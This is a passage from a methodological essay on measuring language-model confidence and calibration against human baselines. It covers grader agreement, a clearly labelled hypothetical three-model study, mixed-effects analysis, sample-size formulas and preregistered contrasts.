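| Checking worked solutions | 68% | 0.00 |
| Confidence in numerical answers | 54% | 0.02 |

Only one task passed the threshold for alpha, and none met both criteria. Oliveira attributes the low values to raters who interpreted the scoring rules differently. But he calculated alpha from the participants' own right and wrong answers, so it measures whether everyone found the same questions easy or hard. If 64% of people get an item right, two people chosen at random will agree on it 54% of the time (0.64² + 0.36²), which is the figure in the bottom row. Such an item has medium difficulty and could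 be very good. Agreement reaches 90% only when about 95% of people get an item right or about 95% get it wrong, so the criterion favours items with ceiling and floor effects. Passing or failing it is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the tasks.

The knowledge-boundary task had a clearer problem. An earlier version ranked the eight models in almost the same order as ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (rank correlation 0.97). A self-assessment task adds nothing if it only reproduces a ranking by knowledge, so Oliveira replaced the items. The correlation is less precise than it looks, because three of the eight ARC scores in the paper's benchmark comparisons are estimates. Still, any new bank should be compared with a knowledge benchmark in this way.

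The replacement also had faults. The models' average on the task fell from 82 to 70, only four of the ten new items distinguished between models, and Oliveira hadn't yet tried them on new people. He excluded the task from his main conclusions. He also acknowledges skipping the standard cycle, in which 10 to 15 people try the items, the tester revises the scoring rules, and another 15 to 20 people try the result. Groups that small can expose confusing instructions but are too small for the item statistics above.

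### A human baseline of one person

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A respondent who guesses among the four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, the human tester scored 0.105, and five models did worse than guessing.

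ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that leading models can match or exceed the human baseline on such tasks. But the baseline is a single volunteer who answered all 200 questions in one session, at one minute each. That is over three hours of continuous work, and one person's results can't show how much people differ or how much tiredness mattered. The gap of 0.002 is also smaller than the variation between runs of the same model (a standard deviation of 0.006 for Claude and 0.012 for Gemini).

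The volunteer had internet access, but the paper doesn't mention any for the models. This matters for questions such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, which a person can try to look up. The volunteer's accuracy is also uncertain. The paper reports 70.5% overall, but the figures for the four equally sized categories (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%.

The supposedly unknowable questions need a larger human trial. The better models reported 25% confidence on them but were right far more often, while the volunteer got 28% right. Some answers may have been guessable from the wrong options. If 50 people also beat chance, the tester would know to rewrite the options. If they didn't, the models may have used knowledge that people lack or patterns that people miss.

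### Why models can't stand in for people

A model can answer as a thousand different participants in an afternoon, so testers may want to use one instead of recruiting people. Song and Hong (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, using a Korean survey that asked people how well they could do 14 digital tasks, such as sending a file, without help. They compared answers from 6,245 adults with answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which answered as 1,300 people with matching ages, education, regions and sexes.

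They used a Rasch model, which assumes that a person's response depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. For right-or-wrong items, it is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The survey had four answer categories, so Song and Hong used a version with a threshold between each pair of neighbouring categories. They estimated difficulty from the human answers and then checked whether the simulated answers fitted.

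The simulated data looked excellent by the usual standard, with a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.94, close to the human figures. But people chose the lowest category in 21.5% of their answers about computers and 13.7% of those about mobile devices, while the model chose it in 0.2% and 0.3%. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% chose the lowest category for every computer task, while none of the simulated people in that group did.

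The simulated answers were also too regular. Infit measures how much answers scatter around the Rasch model's predictions, and its expected value is 1. On 12 of the 14 items, it was between 0.45 and 0.68. A survey designer who trusted these data would have merged the two lowest categories and added only harder items, although the human data showed a need for easier ones too. Giving the language model more information about each person helped only slightly. Even with the information that a person hadn't used the internet for a month, it chose the lowest category for only 17% of that person's computer items, compared with 78% for real people in the same position.

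These were self-reports from one survey, imitated by one model, so they don't show how well models would reproduce people's mistakes on factual questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence closer to that case. It compared 21 models' difficulty ratings for questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the American SAT with results from real test-takers. The average rank correlation was 0.28 overall, but only 0.13 for the medical questions. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.44. The models' ratings were closer to one another than to the human results.

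The models' mistakes, like their ratings, were a poor guide to which questions people find hard. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. Telling a model to act as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Li and colleagues also conclude that models lack introspection, because the models' difficulty ratings barely predicted their own errors. That conclusion goes too far, since the models were rating difficulty for students and had been given the correct answer.

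More capable models may be worse substitutes for people, because fewer questions are hard for them. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of reading and writing items, and the older GPT-4.1 gave the most accurate labels. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result from Brazil, where ten models underestimated difficulty on a national test of 1,031 items. A model can still help a tester find broken instructions or scoring errors before people take part.

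### Estimates before and after a task

A trial with both people and models can also show whether respondents learn about their own performance from doing the task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots in five studies on American football results, the Academy Awards, a drawing game and factual questions. Both groups tended to expect too high a score, according to Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. After the task, people lowered their estimates closer to their real scores, while the chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident.

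Gemini was the most extreme case in the drawing game. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4 right. Cash and colleagues collected their data over two years, using the free versions available at the time. The first study used ChatGPT-3.5 and Google Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. The results therefore describe models several generations older than those of late 2026.

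In that football study, ChatGPT predicted 66.4% of the games correctly and estimated its accuracy at 67.1%. Its weekly estimates missed its actual score by an average of 9.4 percentage points, compared with 15.7 for people. But ChatGPT's estimates hardly varied from week to week, so they give no sign that it could tell good weeks from bad ones. The study also had only nine weeks of results for ChatGPT.

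The tester can include this measure in a pilot by asking for an expected total before the first item and an estimated total after the last, with no feedback in between. A model has to give the second estimate in the same conversation, where it can still see its answers.

### Keeping the conditions comparable

People and models should get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends. The paper also proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education. The Metacognitive Probe's volunteers came mostly from LinkedIn, academic chat groups and direct approaches to AI practitioners. Of these, 97% had a degree and 88% used AI every day, so their results are weak evidence about people in general.

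Identical instructions can affect people and models differently. Some models in *Confidence Bench* refused to quote a word from a copyrighted book, and the scoring treated each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. A person wouldn't usually refuse for that reason. The tester should record such refusals separately from "I don't know", because they don't show whether the model knows the answer.

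Web access changes what the test measures. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the researchers in the football study, told Bittel that a chatbot asked for London's population would have searched the web and reported well-calibrated confidence. The tester should therefore compare models and people when neither can search the web.

Online participants may search anyway or paste the questions into a chatbot, in which case part of the human baseline would come from a model. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) proposes a statistical way to detect chatbot answers in multiple-choice tests. A simpler precaution is to supervise a random subset of participants. If the unsupervised ones do much better, particularly on obscure facts, some of them probably had help. The tester can also promise full payment to anyone who admits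 to looking something up, then analyse those answers separately.

Each person should answer only part of the bank, to limit fatigue. If 500 people each answer 40 random items from a bank of 400, each item gets about 50 answers. Shuffling the order lets the tester compare answers to the same item early and late in a session. If accuracy falls late in the session but confidence doesn't, tired participants will look more overconfident than they would on a shorter test.

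Invented items raise an ethical question, because the tester asks people about things that don't exist. Warning participants beforehand that some items are invented would change the result, as it did in the over-claiming experiments. If an ethics committee agrees, the consent form can instead say that the tester will explain some details only at the end. Afterwards, the tester should show each participant which names were invented, explain why, and let them withdraw their data. This is most important for invented diseases and medicines, which someone might otherwise repeat as fact. The tester should also ask participants not to post the names online.

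The published results should include all these conditions. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers collected them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, evaluators should report the number of human participants and any important differences between the human and model tests.

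### Agreement between human and automated graders

A bank with thousands of open answers needs an automated grader, and the tester has to check its grades against people's. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises using a grader from a different class of model than the one under test, and comparing its grades with human ones across a range of item difficulties. At least two people should grade a sample from every item type separately before they discuss their disagreements. This takes time. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three experts spent about 58 hours in total grading software projects separately and another 28.5 hours reaching a consensus.

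An automated grader can have high raw agreement with people and still be useless. Suppose people read 200 responses to questions about invented entities and decide that 180 reject the invented name and 20 accept it. A grader that marks all 200 as rejections agrees with them 90% of the time but misses every failure. Krippendorff's alpha is about −0.05, which means agreement is slightly worse than chance. The tester should therefore report a table of human grades against automated ones, with separate counts for right answers, wrong answers, rejections and abstentions.

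Grading mistakes distort confidence scores in the same way as wrong answer keys. Oliveira's main result is that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of eight models on one confidence task (88 out of 100) and the worst on another (41). On the second task, the grading program marked four of the model's 12 answers wrong. One was "Robert B. Laughlin", because the key lacked the middle initial, and another was "Lord Ismay", because the key had "Hastings Ismay". A third was that the Hawaiian alphabet has 12 letters, which is correct if the ʻokina isn't counted.

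Accepting just the two names would raise Flash's score under the paper's formula from about 67 to 83, before the penalties for unvaried confidence. (The paper gives the original score as 60.) The penalties would still apply, because Flash reported 100% confidence on 11 of the 12 questions and 95% on the other.

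## How would the results tell the explanations apart?

After running the whole question bank, a tester uses the table of accuracy, answer rates and confidence to work out which explanation fits each model. The study below and its results are invented.

### A hypothetical study

Models U, V and W answer 1,200 open questions, 200 of each type: ordinary items, discipline-specific items, traps (100 popular-error and 100 false-premise), untrapped twins of the traps, fabricated-entity items and obscure real controls. A group of 600 people answers the same questions, 40 each, so each question receives about 20 human answers. No person sees both a trap and its twin.

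For every question, the respondent gives an answer and the probability that it is correct, then keeps or withdraws it. The respondent may deny the question's premise on any item. The first figure in each cell is accuracy, including withdrawn answers. The second is the answer rate, the share of questions on which the respondent keeps an answer to the question as asked. Denials don't count towards this rate, so every answer that does count is wrong on false-premise traps and fabricated-entity items.

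| Items | Model U | Model V | Model W | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% / 99% | 72% / 80% | 66% / 88% | 55% / 70% |
| Discipline-specific | 60% / 98% | 62% / 72% | 58% / 84% | 22% / 34% |
| Popular-error traps | 46% / 98% | 50% / 74% | 30% / 95% | 32% / 78% |
| False-premise traps | 55% / 43% | 24% / 74% | 40% / 56% | 46% / 44% |
| Untrapped twins | 69% / 99% | 73% / 81% | 67% / 88% | 56% / 71% |
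| Fabricated-entity | 20% / 77% | 12% / 50% | 38% / 30% | 50% / 8% |
| Obscure real controls | 24% / 94% | 20% / 54% | 22% / 52% | 3% / 9% |

The next table gives average confidence, first in right answers and then in wrong ones.

| Items | Model U | Model V | Model W | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% / 45% | 88% / 52% | 88% / 64% | 80% / 52% |
| Discipline-specific | 85% / 44% | 86% / 50% | 85% / 62% | 72% / 40% |
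| Popular-error traps | 86% / 47% | 85% / 54% | 84% / 88% | 70% / 72% |
| False-premise traps | 86% / 46% | 86% / 84% | 82% / 80% | 76% / 66% |
| Untrapped twins | 87% / 46% | 88% / 53% | 87% / 65% | 79% / 53% |
| Fabricated-entity | 78% / 16% | 60% / 52% | 74% / 28% | 66% / 18% |
| Obscure real controls | 74% / 34% | 60% / 52% | 66% / 48% | 50% / 15% |

The tester also asks directly, in new conversations and with new people, whether each invented or obscure thing exists.

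| Share said to exist | Model U | Model V | Model W | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented things | 70% | 12% | 30% | 10% |
| Obscure real things | 97% | 60% | 80% | 34% |

On this direct question, all three models separate real from invented names about equally well (d′ is about 1.4). The differences in the first two tables therefore come from how each model uses that ability.

### Reading the results

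Model U fits the threshold account. Its confidence is far lower when it is wrong, but it keeps nearly every answer. It gives the details it makes up about invented names only 16% confidence, yet keeps them for 77% of those names. The presupposition account predicts equal confidence for invented and real names, but U averages 44% for the real names used as controls. The consistency account predicts high confidence in popular errors, and U's confidence in them is 47%.

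A second round, in which keeping a wrong answer loses 3 points, supports this reading. On the popular-error traps, U kept 46 right answers and 52 wrong ones in the first round. In the second, it gives up 42 of those wrong answers and only 5 of the right ones. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a similar gap in real models. Their accuracy generally rose with their stated confidence, but low confidence didn't consistently lead them to reason for longer. The parallel is only partial because that study measured effort instead of abstention.

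Model V fits the presupposition account. Its threshold is reasonable, since on ordinary items it withdraws 34 of its 56 wrong answers and only 6 of its 144 right ones. But it accepts 76 of the 100 false premises, with 84% confidence. When the tester asks about the same facts neutrally ("Did Marie Curie accept her second Nobel Prize?"), V answers correctly in 68 of those 76 cases. When a question takes a name's existence for granted, V's average confidence is also about the same for invented names (52%) as for real ones (54%). It keeps made-up details for half of the invented names, although it classifies only 12% of them as real when asked directly. The tester would still need to repeat the traps with a warning, because V may be detecting the errors but answering as if the premises were true.

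Model W is harder to classify. It is slightly more confident in its popular errors than in its right answers to the same traps. When wrong answers are penalized heavily, it withdraws only 5 of 66 wrong answers and 3 of 29 right ones, which is evidence against the threshold account. The presupposition account doesn't fit either, because W accepts 30% of the invented names whether the question is direct or presupposes that they exist. Its average confidence is 28% for details about invented things and 52% for real ones, whereas the shared-difficulty account predicts no difference. The gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers is almost the same on ordinary and specialist items (24 and 23 points), so there is no sign of field dependence, although the tester would have to check individual fields at equal difficulty.

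Either the familiarity account or the consistency account could still explain W's confidence, because the two properties vary together in these questions. The popular-error traps use famous names and draw the same wrong answer each time, while the invented names are unfamiliar and draw scattered answers.

People keep made-up details for only 8% of the invented names, but they answer only 9% of the questions about real ones, so the 8% reflects general caution, not good judgement. They are also as confident in popular errors as in right answers, as Koriat's students were, so W's failure on the questions that invite these errors is not peculiar to language models.

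### Follow-up items for Model W

To separate the two remaining accounts, the tester has to independently vary how familiar the name is and how much W's answers agree. The tester asks W each candidate question 20 times. The answers count as agreeing if at least 16 are the same, and as scattered if none appears more than five times. The tester keeps 60 questions of each kind, choosing only those whose most common answer is wrong, so that W's confidence can't come from knowing the fact. The tester then confirms the sorting with 20 new answers to each question.

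| Name | W's answers | Example | Familiarity predicts | Consistency predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Agree | What is the capital of British Columbia? | High confidence | High confidence |
| Famous | Scattered | In what year did Isaac Newton's mother die? | High confidence | Low confidence |
| Invented | Agree | In which country is the Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame? | Low confidence | High confidence |
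| Invented | Scattered | When was the Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame founded? | Low confidence | Low confidence |

The two middle rows distinguish the explanations. If W reports about 85% confidence on the questions about Newton-like figures and 30% on the countries, its confidence depends on the name. If the percentages are reversed, its confidence depends on agreement. Similar percentages in both rows would mean that both properties matter or that neither does, and the outer rows would show which. If confidence varies by about 20 points from question to question, 60 questions of each kind are enough to measure the difference between two rows to within about 7 points.

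### The statistical model

Averages can mislead when a few unusual items or people pull them up or down. A mixed-effects model estimates the differences between item types while allowing for this variation:

confidence = b₀ + b₁ × correct + b₂ × type + b₃ × correct × type + item + respondent + error

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With two types, "type" is 0 for ordinary items and 1 for popular-error traps, and each further type adds its own b₂ and b₃. For Model W, b₀ is 64, its average confidence in wrong ordinary answers. Its confidence is 24 points higher than that for right ordinary answers (b₁) and also 24 points higher for wrong answers to traps (b₂). Without an interaction, these would add up to 112% for right answers to traps. The actual figure is 84%, so the interaction b₃ is −28. This is the coefficient of interest because it measures how much less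 W's confidence separates right from wrong answers on traps than on ordinary items.

The item and respondent terms are random effects, which allow some questions to attract more confidence than others from everyone, and some respondents to be more confident than others on everything. As *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains, researchers treat items as random when they want to draw conclusions about all questions of a kind, not only the ones they used. Items can matter more than respondents. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in the judgements of 12 models, differences between items accounted for about 2.5 times as much variation as differences between models.

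The formula should also allow the item term to vary more in some types than in others. In an example from *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli*, 26 people answered two sets of items, and the variance between items was 0.047 in one set and 0.745 in the other. Estimating the two variances separately raised the standard error of the difference between the sets by about a fifth, so a shared variance would have made the result look too certain.

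The tester needs to compare fabricated-entity items with their controls separately, because every answer to the question as asked is wrong. For the other types, the tester can add each item's difficulty to the formula, since right answers come mostly from easier items. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) made this adjustment and found that confidence still predicted correctness.

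The analysis also needs a fallback in case the planned statistical model fails. Confidence ratings in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* ran from 1 to 6, but one language model never gave a 6 in 12,000 trials and another gave a 1 only three times. The planned mixed-effects model produced no usable margins of error, so the researchers fitted a simpler one and treated the confidence results as descriptive.

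### Why repeated runs are not respondents

Because 600 runs of Model V all come from one trained model, they can't substitute for 600 people. They measure how V's answers vary, but not how models differ. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats items as random and repeated calls as replications. It treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose particular models on purpose. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five models as essentially descriptive. In the hypothetical study, the tester would fit the formula with the respondent term to the people's answers, and without that term to each model's answers separately. The conclusions about U, V and W could then extend to similar questions but not to other models.

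Repeated runs don't add new questions either. Suppose a model makes up details for the same 12 of 60 invented names in each of ten runs. If the tester counts these as 600 independent answers, the 20% rate seems accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But the model was tested on only 60 names, so the true margin is about 10 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the runs for each question first, then calculating the margin of error from those averages. Repeats help when a model's answers vary. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

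### How many questions are enough?

The usual 95% margin for a rate p measured on n items is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 60 invented names and a 20% fabrication rate, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60), or about 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 12% to 32%. The difference matters most when the measured rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a model makes up nothing about 60 names, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 6%.

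Comparing two rates takes more items. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 35%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of items needed in each set is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average, 27.5%. The result is (1.238 + 0.523)² / 0.0225, or about 138 items per type. A bank with 60 items of each type would usually miss a difference of this size.

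Pairing can considerably reduce the number of names needed. Suppose a model accepts 20% of invented names when asked directly and 35% when the question takes their existence for granted. To detect this difference without pairing, the tester needs 138 names for each form of question, or 276 in total. With pairing, the tester asks about every name both ways, and only the names that the model accepts one way and rejects the other help to measure the difference. If the model accepts 4% of names only on the direct question and 19% only on the other, the standard formula for paired rates gives 78 names, which takes 156 questions instead of 276.

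The saving depends on how closely the two answers are related. If they were unrelated, the tester would need about 141 names, so pairing would reduce the number of names to invent but not the number of questions. Traps and their twins pair in the same way, but invented names and their controls match less closely, so the saving there is probably smaller. Miller also recommends pairing when two models answer the same questions. He says this reduces variance by a third when the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but his own formula gives a half. With that correction, his example of a test that can detect a 3-point difference would need about 727 questions, not 969.

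These calculations assume that items are independent, and names from one template may not be. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 mathematics problems in different ways. The model's score varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. A rough correction multiplies the required number of items by the design effect:

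design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between items from the same template. With ten names per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 138 names become about 262. More templates would be a cheaper solution than more names. In the mixed-effects model, the tester should add a template term and keep the item term, since *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) finds that it is the item term that captures the benefit of pairing.

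### Contrasts to register in advance

With seven rows, four groups and several measures, a tester who looks at the results first can find support for almost any account. Registering the main comparisons beforehand, with the result that would count against each account, prevents this. For the hypothetical study, four would be enough:

| Contrast | Account | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
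| Confidence in right and wrong answers, on popular-error traps and ordinary items | Consistency | The gap is about as large on the traps |
| Acceptance of the same invented names, in direct questions and in questions that assume they exist | Presupposition | The model accepts about as many either way |
| Confidence in details about invented things and their real controls | Shared-difficulty | Confidence is clearly lower for invented things |
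| Right and wrong answers given up when errors become costly | Threshold | The model gives up similar shares of both |

Words such as "about" and "similar" need numerical definitions. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two figures are equal, because the test may be too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets equivalence bounds in advance, which define the largest difference that still counts as none. Suppose the tester sets the bound at 10 points. Model V's confidence differed by 2 points between invented and real names, with a margin of about 4, so the whole plausible range lies within the bound.

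Four contrasts on three models make 12 tests. If the tests were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Dividing the 5% by 12 brings that chance back down to about 5%, but it raises the sample needed from 138 to 242 items per type, or from 78 to 138 names for the paired comparison. The study's 200 invented names are therefore enough for the paired comparison but not for an unpaired one.

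Researchers can depart from a registered plan as long as they report the change. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the registered method for training a model to state its confidence failed, but a modified version worked well. The paper presents both results and identifies the second as a later addition. Cacioli also reported that his switch from meta-d′ to another measure departed from his registered plan.

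### Control sets and false readings

Besides using control questions about obscure but real things and matching questions without the trap, the tester can run the same model twice under identical conditions to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The tester can also instruct a model to report 95% confidence every time. Because that confidence never varies, an analysis that finds good sensitivity must contain an error.

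*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) gives an example of registered controls. Bogdan predicted that telling models to reason step by step would make them worse at recognizing unresolvable questions, such as forecasts of unprecedented events. Seven models answered 31 of these questions and 14 controls with definite answers, six in arithmetic and eight in probability. Before collecting the data, Bogdan decided that the prediction would succeed only if reasoning lowered accuracy on the unresolvable questions by more than 6 points and the probability that it did more harm on them than on the controls was over 95%. A clear effect in the opposite direction, or an effect smaller than 3 points, would have counted against the prediction.

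When the models answered directly, they recognized 77.1% of the unsettled questions as unsettled. When they were told to reason first, that figure fell by an average of 12.7 points, while accuracy on the controls fell by only 1.7. If longer replies caused more mistakes in general or confused the scoring program, accuracy on the controls should have fallen sharply too. This comparison is useful even if Bogdan's theory of why reasoning does harm is wrong.

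The controls are less reassuring in detail. Their average was flat, but one small model dropped more than 20 points and two others gained. Bogdan hadn't yet computed three other control analyses he had registered. In another registered check, he let the effect of reasoning vary by item, and the probability that reasoning did more harm on the unsettled questions fell from 1.00 to 0.935, below his own threshold.

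The controls also can't rule out that an instruction merely made models less willing to choose "cannot be determined". That would produce the same results, because this option was the right response to every unsettled question and never to a control. Ruling this out would require adding controls that ask for forecasts the models could work out, with "cannot be determined" among the options.
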